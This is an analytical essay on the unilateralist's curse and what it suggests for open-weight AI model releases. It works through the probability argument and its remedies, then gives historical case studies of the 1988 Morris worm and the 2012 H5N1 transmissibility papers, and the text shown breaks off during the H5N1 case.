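# Acting alone on risks that everyone bears: five cases outside AI and what they suggest for open-weight models

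## Why one actor can impose a risk on everyone

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the numerical parameters that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a hosted service, or it can publish them in an open-weight release, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from models that a company reserves for its own staff to models published with their data and code, and calls open-weight releases irreversible.

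Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer who misuses it, or withdraw the model altogether, but it can do neither once the weights are public. Users can remove the safety measures or train the model further on dangerous material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that the developer also can no longer monitor for misuse as it could on its own service. But public weights also give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they couldn't otherwise get, and let independent researchers examine the model directly.

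OpenAI faced this choice in 2025 with a model called gpt-oss. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company delayed the release in July for more safety tests and trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available, and released it. Hundreds of versions without the guardrails have appeared since. The tests may well have been good, but OpenAI applied its own standards and needed no outside approval to release the model.

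A unilateral act is an act by one person, group or firm that needs no one else's agreement to take effect. A shared risk is a possible harm that falls largely on people who had no part in the decision. Publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model would be a unilateral act that creates a shared risk, and people did similar things long before language models existed.

### The unilateralist's curse

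In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of a general tendency. When many people are able to do something harmful, the harm can happen even if only the most optimistic of them goes ahead.

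Their model is short. Suppose that several actors could each take some step, that all of them want only what is good for everyone, and that the step is in fact harmful. None of them knows this. Each forms an estimate of the step's value, equal to the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. Call *p* the chance that any one actor errs far enough upwards to act. That actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all *n* actors hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so the chance that somebody acts is

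1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* = 0.05, each actor judges the harmful step correctly 19 times in 20. The chance that at least one of them makes a mistake is 5% with one actor, about 23% with five, about 64% with twenty, and about 92% with fifty. The chance rises because more actors could be wrong, although none of them is more reckless than before. Bostrom and colleagues give a harsher example, in which errors follow a bell curve and the step's true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each actor then has roughly a 16% chance of misjudging the step, and with four actors the mistake is about as likely as not.

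Even when each person is unlikely to make a mistake, a large enough group will probably include someone who does. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, applied the argument to the laboratory construction of a virus related to smallpox, and considered the case where one scientist in a hundred pursues work that should be left alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently has a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

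Economists know a similar effect from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever has most overestimated the prize's value. In both settings, the highest estimate decides the outcome, even if the average estimate is quite accurate. As the group grows, the highest estimate rises further above the true value.

### Pooling, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position should become just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this.

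The obvious remedy is to talk first. Actors who share their data and reasoning make fewer mistakes, and lowering *p*, each actor's chance of error, makes a large difference. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, gives an example of ten organisations that each misjudge a hard case 10% of the time. Left to themselves, they all avoid the mistake about 35% of the time. If criticism from inside and outside lowers each error rate to 3%, that figure rises to about 74%. But talking takes time, the parties may not know of one another, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sometimes the information itself is the hazard, and sharing it with everyone concerned would be the act in dispute.

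An actor who cannot consult anyone can still correct for its own optimism. Its decision matters only if everyone else has held back, and if they have, they probably saw something it missed. It should therefore assume that the others have held back when it estimates the value of acting. In one worked example, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of two actors should act only if it estimates the value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. They doubt that many people could do this calculation in practice, and they are probably right.

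The remaining option is deference, in which actors keep their own opinions but let an existing law or institution, a majority vote, or a single appointed person decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member of the group decide, removes the bias, because the outcome then depends on that person's errors instead of the most optimistic person's. American microbiologists did something more sensible in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the work.

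The benefit of deference is easy to compute for five independent actors who each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one and a 5% chance of the reverse.

| Rule among five actors | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 23% | about 3 in 10 million |
| One appointed decider | 5% | 5% |
| Majority vote | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |
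| Any one may block | about 3 in 10 million | 23% |

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because any one actor can then block something beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two problems as formally equivalent with the sign reversed, and cite treaties that need every signatory and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as examples of the second. A rule that let any one government block an open-weight release would stop almost every harmful release, but also many useful ones. The arithmetic favours some form of majority or delegated decision over letting any one actor release or any one actor block, at least if a harmful release and a lost good one matter about equally. A bias towards blocking is easier to defend where the harm could be catastrophic and the benefit is modest.

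### Where the model fits badly

All of these percentages assume that actors err independently, but real actors read the same papers and run the same tests. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note this in a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working version of their article. If twenty developers share one blind spot completely, they amount to a single actor, and the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake drops from 64% to 5%. But a majority vote would then be no safer than one developer's decision, because all twenty would be wrong together. According to the same working paper, mild correlation does little damage to majority voting. Voting becomes unreliable when an apparent majority rests on one source. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion from a single guru, while the dissenting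 10% reached theirs separately. Counting heads in that population would badly misjudge the weight of the evidence.

The actors in the model are also naive: each follows its own impression without considering what it implies that the others haven't acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a game-theoretic post, proves that altruistic actors who reason strategically would not all behave this way. In its main example, fifteen researchers could each publish a risky paper, and each one's private impression is right 75% of the time. If they can't communicate, their best strategy is to act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time. Even then, if the paper is harmful, there is roughly a 43% chance that somebody publishes it, compared with 99% if they all simply follow their impressions.

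*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people mostly do not reason like that. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants in total. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with members of the public. People tended to impose an outcome as soon as it looked slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad surprise and sometimes declined to act for that reason. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. But when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high, aversion to blame reduced the excess. This matters for AI because a small group of developers may behave better than the formula predicts, though a large group may not.

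Unlike the actors in the model, real actors are not all altruists. A developer may win customers or standing from a release whose risks fall on others, and a scientist may win a prize. People may therefore go ahead out of self-interest as well as honest error, so in this respect the formula understates the chance that someone will act.

But society has developed defences that the model leaves out. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but asks how often it matters. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of trials exist to catch mistakes. He writes that a single city could perhaps afford to put sulphates into the stratosphere, but that it is hard to imagine one completing a project of global consequence against the opposition of the rest of the world. He thinks the curse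 matters most for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he said future AI combines all three. The later discussion of open weights covers how much regulation has caught up since 2016.

The model also assumes that an initiative either happens or doesn't, which fits open weights poorly. Developers release AI models one after another, and the effect of each release depends on what people can already get. Commey (2026) models this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* Withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, and if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction can leave the attackers ahead. But each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, comes out best under some set of assumptions, so he does not conclude that release is right. OpenAI judged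 gpt-oss against models that already existed, a standard that Özcan and colleagues call a moving target. If every developer reasons that way, each release raises the baseline for the next, and a series of small steps can add up to a large change that nobody chose.

### Harm and the right to decide

The most uncomfortable objection is that some unilateral acts in history did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds examples including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that a general preference for conformity would be another obstacle to progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done net good if people had always followed it. They suggest that successful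 mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of unilateral action helped.

The result of a vote on Ellsberg's leak depends on who gets to vote. He would have lost among officials with clearance but might have won among the American public. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of three capable actors favour a project while nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it, and they leave open which group should count. Their working paper also describes a practical problem with widening the vote, which is that outsiders cannot judge a dangerous discovery without learning what it is. This is less of a problem for model weights, because a developer can let outsiders test a model through a hosted service before publishing anything.

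One objection to acting alone is that the actor might be mistaken. Another, the legitimacy objection, is that the actor had no right to decide for others, whether or not harm followed. Someone who drains a village pond because he thinks it breeds disease may be right about the disease and still have had no right to drain it. This objection concerns how the decision was made, so no outcome can settle it. A claim of harm, by contrast, depends on evidence about what happened or was likely to happen, and a good outcome can count against it.

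Releasing a model's weights lets more people use and adapt it, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that this does little to give the wider public influence over how societies govern AI. People often confuse the two, partly because openness sounds democratic. The paper also argues that private laboratories probably should not make the decision to publish alone. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that if the public would rather restrict access to some systems, democratic control may require restrictions that hinder open development. Neither argument shows that any particular release did damage. A developer who withholds a useful model also decides for others, but can still release it later.

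### Choosing the cases

The five cases outside AI are the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988; the 2012 papers on making H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals; the dumping of iron into the Pacific off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in western Canada, in the same year; the gene-edited babies announced in China in 2018; and the private releases of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere since 2022. In each, a person or small group could act without wider agreement, other people stood to bear at least part of any harm, and institutions responded publicly enough to leave a record. But programs and scientific papers spread by copying, as model weights do, while each new release of iron or sulphur requires more material and another trip.

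These cases are famous, which skews the sample, because people who hold back seldom leave much of a trace. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of technologies that states or firms delayed or abandoned, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas thinks the true number is higher because unbuilt technologies tend to be forgotten. Unilateral acts can also go unnoticed. The horsepox synthesis drew protests from biosecurity experts and the *Washington Post*'s editorial board. But according to *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020), hardly anyone seemed to notice when the company that had funded the synthesis announced in January 2020 that it had made vaccinia, another relative of smallpox.

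So the five cases are better evidence about what people objected to once an act became public, and about what the responses changed, than about how often things happen. They cannot give a value for *p* or show what share of unilateral acts end badly. They also cannot show how often institutions react, because a strong reaction is part of what made these cases famous.

The same questions apply to every case. Who acted, and could they do it without anyone's consent? Who was exposed to the risk? What rules existed at the time? (Breaking a rule and finding a gap in the rules call for different remedies.) Which of the critics' objections were about harm, and which were about legitimacy? How did governments, funders, journals, courts and professions respond? Did the same actor, or anyone else, do it again? The last question is the best available test of whether the response worked, but a weak one,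 because people also stop when they run out of money or lose interest.

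## The Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. By the next morning it had slowed or stopped machines at many leading research centres in the United States. The program was a worm, meaning that it ran and spread by itself, though the press and the government mostly called it a virus, a term for code that has to attach itself to another program.

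The internet of 1988 connected about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, laboratories and unclassified military sites. No organisation was in charge of all of it. William Scherlis, who helped run the response from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, later told Communications of the ACM that most users had known one another and often left their doors unlocked.

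### What Morris built

Morris wanted to show that security on the network was poor, according to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). His program got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common network programs, guessing passwords, and using arrangements that let a user of one machine log in to another without a password. It did not delete or alter files. He meant it to spread widely, use little computing time, and go unnoticed.

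Many copies on one machine would have attracted attention, so Morris had the program check whether a copy was already running before it installed another. But he worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking the signal that a copy was present. He therefore made the program install itself anyway one time in seven. He expected the extra copies to do no harm, because shutting a computer down would clear them and most computers were shut down every week or two.

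Morris badly underestimated how often the copies would try the same machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts between midnight and 7:30 in the morning, according to the chronology in *The Internet Worm Incident*, by Spafford of Purdue University. A vulnerable machine that accepted one in seven of 225 attempts would have been running about 32 extra copies by 7:30, each trying to enter more machines. Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight. Spafford, who had studied the reconstructed code, thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main reason that machines became overloaded. He also found that copies that detected another copy delayed shutting down, which made the overload worse.

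Morris added the rule so that the machines' owners could not refuse his program, and it caused most of the damage.

How much Morris intended is less certain than the court's summary suggests. He declined to speak to Cornell's investigators on his lawyer's advice. Spafford, writing before the trial, complained that people were excusing Morris as a harmless experimenter when nobody knew his motive. Spafford accepted that the lack of destructive code counted in Morris's favour, since someone that skilled could easily have added some. But the program also had no mechanism to stop it spreading, and Spafford thought an accidental release unlikely. Morris had also tried to hide his part by releasing the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. The evidence fits a deliberate release whose effects Morris did not intend.

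### How many machines

Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected. Nearly all accounts give a figure of 6,000, which the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced to its source (GAO, 1989). Someone at MIT had estimated that the worm infected 10% of the machines there, and others applied that percentage to all 60,000 computers on the internet.

There was no good reason to think MIT was typical, because the worm ran on only two families of computer and sites had very different numbers of them. At SRI, a research institute in California, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one centre and found between a third and a half of them infected. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found the worm on six of its 825 unclassified computers, according to its own history of the episode, although early warning and a quick disconnection helped. A Harvard researcher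 who surveyed users over the network put the total number of infected machines between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's figure of less than 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. The lower range looks more likely, and 6,000 is better read as an upper limit.

Estimates of the cost are even less reliable. The same Harvard researcher suggested between $100,000 and $10 million, but two sites, Livermore and NASA's Ames Research Center, told GAO that they had lost $100,000 and $72,500, mostly in staff time, so the bottom of that range can't be right. Another estimate was $96 million, which Cornell's investigators called grossly exaggerated and self-serving, according to *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*, a summary that Geymont (1989) posted to an online discussion group.

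The worm therefore did modest harm, with a few days of work lost but no data. But computer experts told GAO that slight changes would have let it erase files, or alter them without anyone noticing for weeks. The people exposed to that risk included staff at military sites and medical research centres who had never heard of Morris.

### Two days of improvised repair

Volunteers stopped the worm. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed an unusual load on a machine on Wednesday night, worked out one of the ways the worm was getting in, and sent out a first fix before six the next morning. Groups at MIT, Purdue and elsewhere captured copies and began to analyze them. Berkeley had published fixes for both software flaws by late Thursday, and most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening.

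The volunteers worked fast, but much of their work was wasted because they had no reliable way to reach one another. According to Spafford's chronology, a programmer at Berkeley worked out the second software flaw at about eight on Thursday morning, but his colleagues didn't read his message for more than twelve hours. Two people at Purdue found the same flaw that evening, but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the building. An hour later somebody at MIT also worked it out and telephoned Berkeley. Meanwhile, Purdue had discovered that the first repair was not enough, because machines that had it caught the worm again. People at Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than twelve hours but had not announced it.

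Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, but this also cut them off from the repairs, which mostly travelled over the same network.

Morris's attempt to undo the damage failed for a similar reason. When he saw how quickly the program was multiplying, he called a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The network was so overloaded by the worm that the warning took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. By then a group at MIT had more or less finished reconstructing the program's code without it. Morris could start the worm by himself, but once it was out he had no more power to stop it than anyone else.

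### From the post-mortem to CERT

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, held a meeting to review the incident. (The Center's chief scientist was Morris's father, also called Robert Morris.) More than 75 people came, according to the proceedings in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), though Spafford remembered about 50. Those attending agreed that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not government staff, had beaten the worm. They recommended a permanent coordination centre and a team of specialists who could assemble quickly. They also wanted an emergency channel over telephone lines, a single government contact for the press, and continued good relations with the network of scientists, whose trust the government would need.

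DARPA set up the coordination centre quickly. Scherlis and a colleague at the agency had proposed something similar in a memo six days after the attack. According to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research met the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, and the two agreed to set up a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on 6 December. Spafford attributes its founding to another break-in, on 29 November, which led officials to cut the link between the military and research networks. But the agreement came before that break-in, which can at most have sped up the founding.

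CERT began with five people in Pittsburgh and more than a hundred specialists on call. It collected reports of weaknesses, passed on repairs and coordinated the response to emergencies. It had no authority over anyone, so sites could ignore its advice. CERT's staff told GAO that they would have to earn the community's confidence. The Department of Energy set up its own team at Livermore in February 1989.

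GAO published its findings in June 1989 in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*. It approved of the new teams but thought a gap remained, since nobody set security policy for the internet as a whole. It recommended that the President's Science Advisor coordinate a group from the agencies that funded the research networks. The group would set policy and direction, support the work already under way, and bring in users and software companies.

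The investigators had found that the weaknesses went well beyond one student's program. Many administrators looked after computers only part-time, between research projects. More than a month after the worm, several software companies had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the flaws it used. Publishing a repair also carried a risk, because it revealed the flaw to intruders, who could exploit it before administrators installed the repair. Berkeley had sent out a repair for a different flaw in October 1988, and intruders used that flaw in November and December to enter unrepaired machines.

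### What Cornell and the engineers objected to

Cornell's provost appointed a commission, whose report appeared in spring 1989. Meredith (1989) summarised it for the university's newspaper in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*. The commission found that Morris had acted alone. It called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and accused him of reckless disregard for them. Cornell suspended him for at least a year.

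The commission rejected the argument, made by some people, that Morris did everyone a favour by exposing weak security. It said that the flaws in the operating system were already well known and that any gain in public awareness was an accident. It added that society does not condone burglary even though burglary makes people more careful about locks. This comparison is a form of the legitimacy objection. Researchers had also trusted one another enough to leave their machines fairly open, and the commission regarded the breach of that trust as a loss even if some good came of it.

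The commission was more forgiving about what Morris had done before the release. Universities and software companies disagreed over whether people who found security flaws should report them, and nobody had given him clear guidance, so the commission found it hard to fault him for keeping quiet. He had no obvious responsible way to make his point, but that did not make releasing a worm a good alternative.

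Many other skilled programmers could have done what Morris did. They commonly knew about the weaknesses and had presumably noticed what a self-spreading program could do with them. The case is close to the unilateralist's curse, since all of them held back except Morris, who misjudged one number.

The Internet Activities Board, a technical committee that oversaw the network's standards, responded in January with a statement of principle, *Ethics and the Internet* (1989), also known as RFC 1087. The board called access to the internet a privilege and listed conduct it considered unethical: purposely seeking unauthorised access, disrupting the network's intended use, wasting resources, destroying the integrity of data, or compromising users' privacy. Because the list covered only purposeful conduct, part of it might not have applied to Morris, who did not mean to clog the network. But the board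 added that experiments on the internet could affect everyone who used it, and that negligence in conducting them was unacceptable. The board could not punish anyone, and its statement mostly put into words what careful researchers already believed.

### United States v. Morris

In 1989 it was far from clear that Morris had committed a federal crime. The closest law was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which no court had applied to a worm or virus. GAO doubted that it covered every such case, because a program that arrived by electronic mail had come in by a permitted route, and one that only slowed a computer down might not count as preventing its use.

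In July 1989 a grand jury indicted Morris on a single felony count, which carried up to five years in prison (Markoff, 1989, *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*). A jury convicted him. In May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, fined him $10,050, and ordered him to pay the costs of his supervision.

Morris's appeal depended largely on the word "intentionally". The Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information, or prevents its authorised use, causing losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, so the government had to prove he meant to cause the loss. Some of the legislative history supported him. A House committee had described the offence as one of "malicious damage", and a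 Senate report referred to people who intentionally alter or destroy data.

The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 law put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986, Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and put that word only before the access. The judges also reasoned that Congress meant the word to protect people who stumbled into someone else's files by mistake, which is a concern about how a person gets in. Once someone has deliberately entered without permission, the government need not show that he also intended the harm that followed.

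Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that permission to use some computers did not extend to others. He had exploited a hole in the mail program to enter machines where he had no account, rather than using the program to send mail.

The legal scholar Kerr cites a 1996 case, *United States v. Sablan*, in which a different appeals court took the same view of intent and refused to require intent to damage under the 1994 version of the law. Under this view, the person who broke in bore the risk of miscalculation, so Morris could be guilty even if he had expected almost no disruption. His intentions seem to have counted at sentencing, since his sentence was far below the maximum.

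### Which responses lasted

CERT continued after the emergency. Its founders expected many such teams, and in 1990 they helped create an international forum for teams to share information. By the time of a retrospective in Communications of the ACM, the forum had 313 member teams in 68 countries. The original team had grown to 250 people with a budget of $70 million, and the Department of Homeland Security had used it as a template for a national team in 2003. Scherlis thought it was better that no single team had taken over, because nobody would have trusted it enough. CERT's lack of authority may also have helped it gain trust, because sites could report an embarrassing break-in without giving a regulator evidence against themselves.

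Neither these teams nor the prosecution stopped people from releasing harmful programs. CERT's director told Communications of the ACM that tens of thousands of new virus variants were appearing every day. Worms kept appearing too, including WannaCry, which spread from machine to machine on its own and disrupted British hospitals in 2017. Morris doesn't seem to have released another harmful program. According to LLNL, he became a professor at MIT and co-founded a company that Yahoo bought for nearly $50 million. The conviction may have deterred other students with careers to protect, but nobody can say how many.

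One prosecution was unlikely to do more, because most of the people who came later were probably not much like Morris. He was a careless experimenter who left out destructive code, tried to limit the load on each machine, and looked for a way to stop the worm when it went wrong. Clear rules on reporting flaws, a supervisor who asked questions, or a trial on a closed network might well have prevented the incident. A malicious author wants the damage, so he has no reason to send a warning. He is also not making an honest mistake, so pooling opinions with him would achieve nothing.

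Repairs, backups and a response team that people can phone help whatever the author's motive, which is a large part of CERT's appeal as a model for handling AI incidents. But these measures limit harm only after someone has acted, and the 1988 worm was an easy case. It destroyed nothing, and administrators could remove it by restarting a machine and closing the holes it had come through.

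## The H5N1 transmissibility papers of 2012

Unlike Morris with his worm, the scientists who made a bird flu virus spread between mammals had official backing. They had public money, and an expert panel had asked for work of this kind. But almost nobody considered whether the results would be safe to publish until the papers had reached the journals.

H5N1 is a type of influenza that started devastating bird populations in 1997. People seldom catch it, and those who do mostly get it from poultry, but by 2012 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person. Health officials worried that it might start to, because hardly anyone would have been immune.

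### What the two groups reported

Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each created a virus derived from H5N1 that could spread between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because they think the animals' response to flu is a good guide to the human one. According to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the two groups worked independently, so one group holding back would not have kept the discovery from the world.

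Spread between ferrets does not prove that a virus would spread between people, and the two viruses were not equally worrying. Kawaoka's was less able to cause disease. Fouchier's was harder to judge, and he had alarmed people by describing it in ominous terms at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Some experts learned only in February 2012 that the viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a feature that Nature ran that May. Part of the early alarm therefore rested on a misunderstanding. But a new flu that kills only a small share of the people who catch it can still be catastrophic if it infects enough of them.

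Critics feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory by accident, or that someone might use the published papers to recreate it and cause harm. These dangers call for different precautions. Leaving details out of a paper doesn't stop the virus from escaping, and people can still use instructions already in print after the experiments stop.

The researchers answered that the work would help protect people, because health agencies could check wild viruses for the dangerous changes and vaccine developers could start earlier. Other defenders argued that science depends on openness. The surveillance argument depends on countries collecting samples and analysing them in time to act, and the vaccine argument on a natural pandemic strain resembling the one in the laboratory. Both assumptions were reasonable but uncertain, as were the critics' estimates of the danger.

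### How unilateral the work was

In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, convened a panel to set priorities for bird flu research. The panel called for experiments on how the virus might come to spread between people. NIH then commissioned and funded several projects, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, so their experiments do not fit the definition of a unilateral act well.

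All this agreement was about questions other than misuse, and a panel of any size will miss a danger that none of its members is looking for. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, told Scientific American that it had paid close attention to biosafety, meaning the precautions against accidental infection or escape. Concerns about dual use, the possibility that someone could use beneficial research to do harm, "didn't really surface", he said.

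After someone posted anthrax spores to several public figures in 2001, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to work out how to handle research that terrorists might exploit. The resulting Fink report of 2004 listed seven types of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, later nicknamed the "deadly sins". Paul Keim, a microbiologist, thought the bird flu work included at least two of them, because it changed which animals the virus could infect and made the virus more transmissible.

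Keim was acting chair of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel the government had created on the Fink report's advice. In 2007 the board recommended that researchers and institutions report possible dangers at the earliest stage of a project. Scientists resisted new paperwork, and the government did little to act on the recommendation. No policy required such early reports when the two groups did their experiments.

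Publishing the papers came closer to a unilateral act. The NSABB could only advise, so under American rules the decision belonged to the authors and the journals. Anyone in the world might bear the consequences, and nobody could take the information back. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, repeatedly warned his colleagues that "you can't unring a bell", though he supported the research itself.

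### The advice to withhold details

On 12 October 2011, eight members of the NSABB began receiving the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

The board had reviewed a few sensitive papers before and had never asked for cuts. In 2005 it recommended full publication of two papers on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed millions of people. Keim later regretted that the board had not had more time to consider those papers, because they raised many of the same questions as the H5N1 papers.

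This time, on 21 November, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Many accounts date the recommendation to December, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, announced that it would follow the board's advice. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked the idea of withholding anything, but changed his mind after concluding that other people could repeat the work too easily.

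Almost everyone disliked the compromise. The researchers objected to the cuts, and outsiders objected to being refused the data. Keim recalled that the government couldn't work out how to share the data selectively. David Fidler, a professor of international law, found the official position absurd: "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it."

In January 2012 the two groups and other flu researchers called for a pause on work that might create highly dangerous and transmissible forms of H5N1. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The scientists best placed to repeat the experiments agreed to wait while others discussed the risks. But the pause was voluntary, and it came after the experiments behind the dispute. It could prevent further accidents and discoveries for a while, but it could not settle what to do with the papers.

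### Who was entitled to decide

Members of the NSABB said the questions needed international discussion. The NSABB was an American board advising on a risk that everyone shared, and one of the papers came from a Dutch laboratory. The board's advice would also have determined which foreign officials could see data that might help them detect a pandemic.

At a closed World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in mid-February, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their results, and the participants recommended publishing both papers in full. According to the National Academies, WHO wanted publication to wait until the remaining questions about security and public communication were addressed. The meeting brought in people from more countries, but most participants were academic flu researchers, so it added little professional variety.

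For WHO the dispute was also about virus samples. Scientists who track influenza depend on samples from countries with outbreaks. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share its samples, complaining that companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. Governments did not agree until 2011 on a framework that linked sharing viruses with sharing information and benefits. If health officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, could not read the most important results about the virus, they might well wonder why they should keep supplying samples.

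The legitimacy objection applied to both options. Publishing would expose people to a risk they had not accepted, while withholding would let a board in one country decide who could learn about a danger other countries already lived with. A more representative international body might have had a better claim to choose, but none existed with the authority to do so.

### The board reverses itself

NIH asked the NSABB to reconsider, and the board met in Maryland on 29 and 30 March 2012. The authors had revised their manuscripts, adding material on the benefits of the research and their safety measures. The voting members read the new versions in silence for two hours while about 60 officials and administrators looked on. They also questioned Fouchier, reportedly for another two hours.

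Francis Collins, NIH's director, told the board that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Selective access might also endanger the agreement on sharing viruses. The members concluded that they could only recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

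The two-thirds majority for publishing Fouchier's paper in the second vote reflected which of two unwelcome options the members disliked less, not a finding that the paper was safe. Keim reported that even the twelve who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. He and several colleagues would still have preferred controlled access, but it was no longer available.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said the new data had not reduced his concern. He also felt he had too little time to assess results that no outside scientist had reviewed. Osterholm complained in a letter that the presentations were one-sided in favour of full publication. The official in charge of the board disputed this. If Osterholm was right, the members were not forming independent judgements, so the size of the majority means less.

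Critics also pointed to a conflict of interest. NIH had chosen and funded the research, and it also managed the board that was judging the dangers. Many of the board's members received NIH funding too. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that paid for the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

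Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June. Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak or an attack to either paper. That's only somewhat reassuring, because even if the chance of a disaster had been 1% a year, the world would have had about an 87% chance of getting through the following fourteen years without one.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a stronger power than the NSABB and used it, telling Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his revised paper to Science, an American journal. European Union rules on dual-use exports cover certain pathogens and technical information about them, but exempt basic scientific research. Fouchier thought the exemption covered his work. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012.

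Erasmus Medical Center went to court to argue that Ron Fouchier had never needed an export licence to publish his H5N1 paper. A Dutch district court sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers require a licence.

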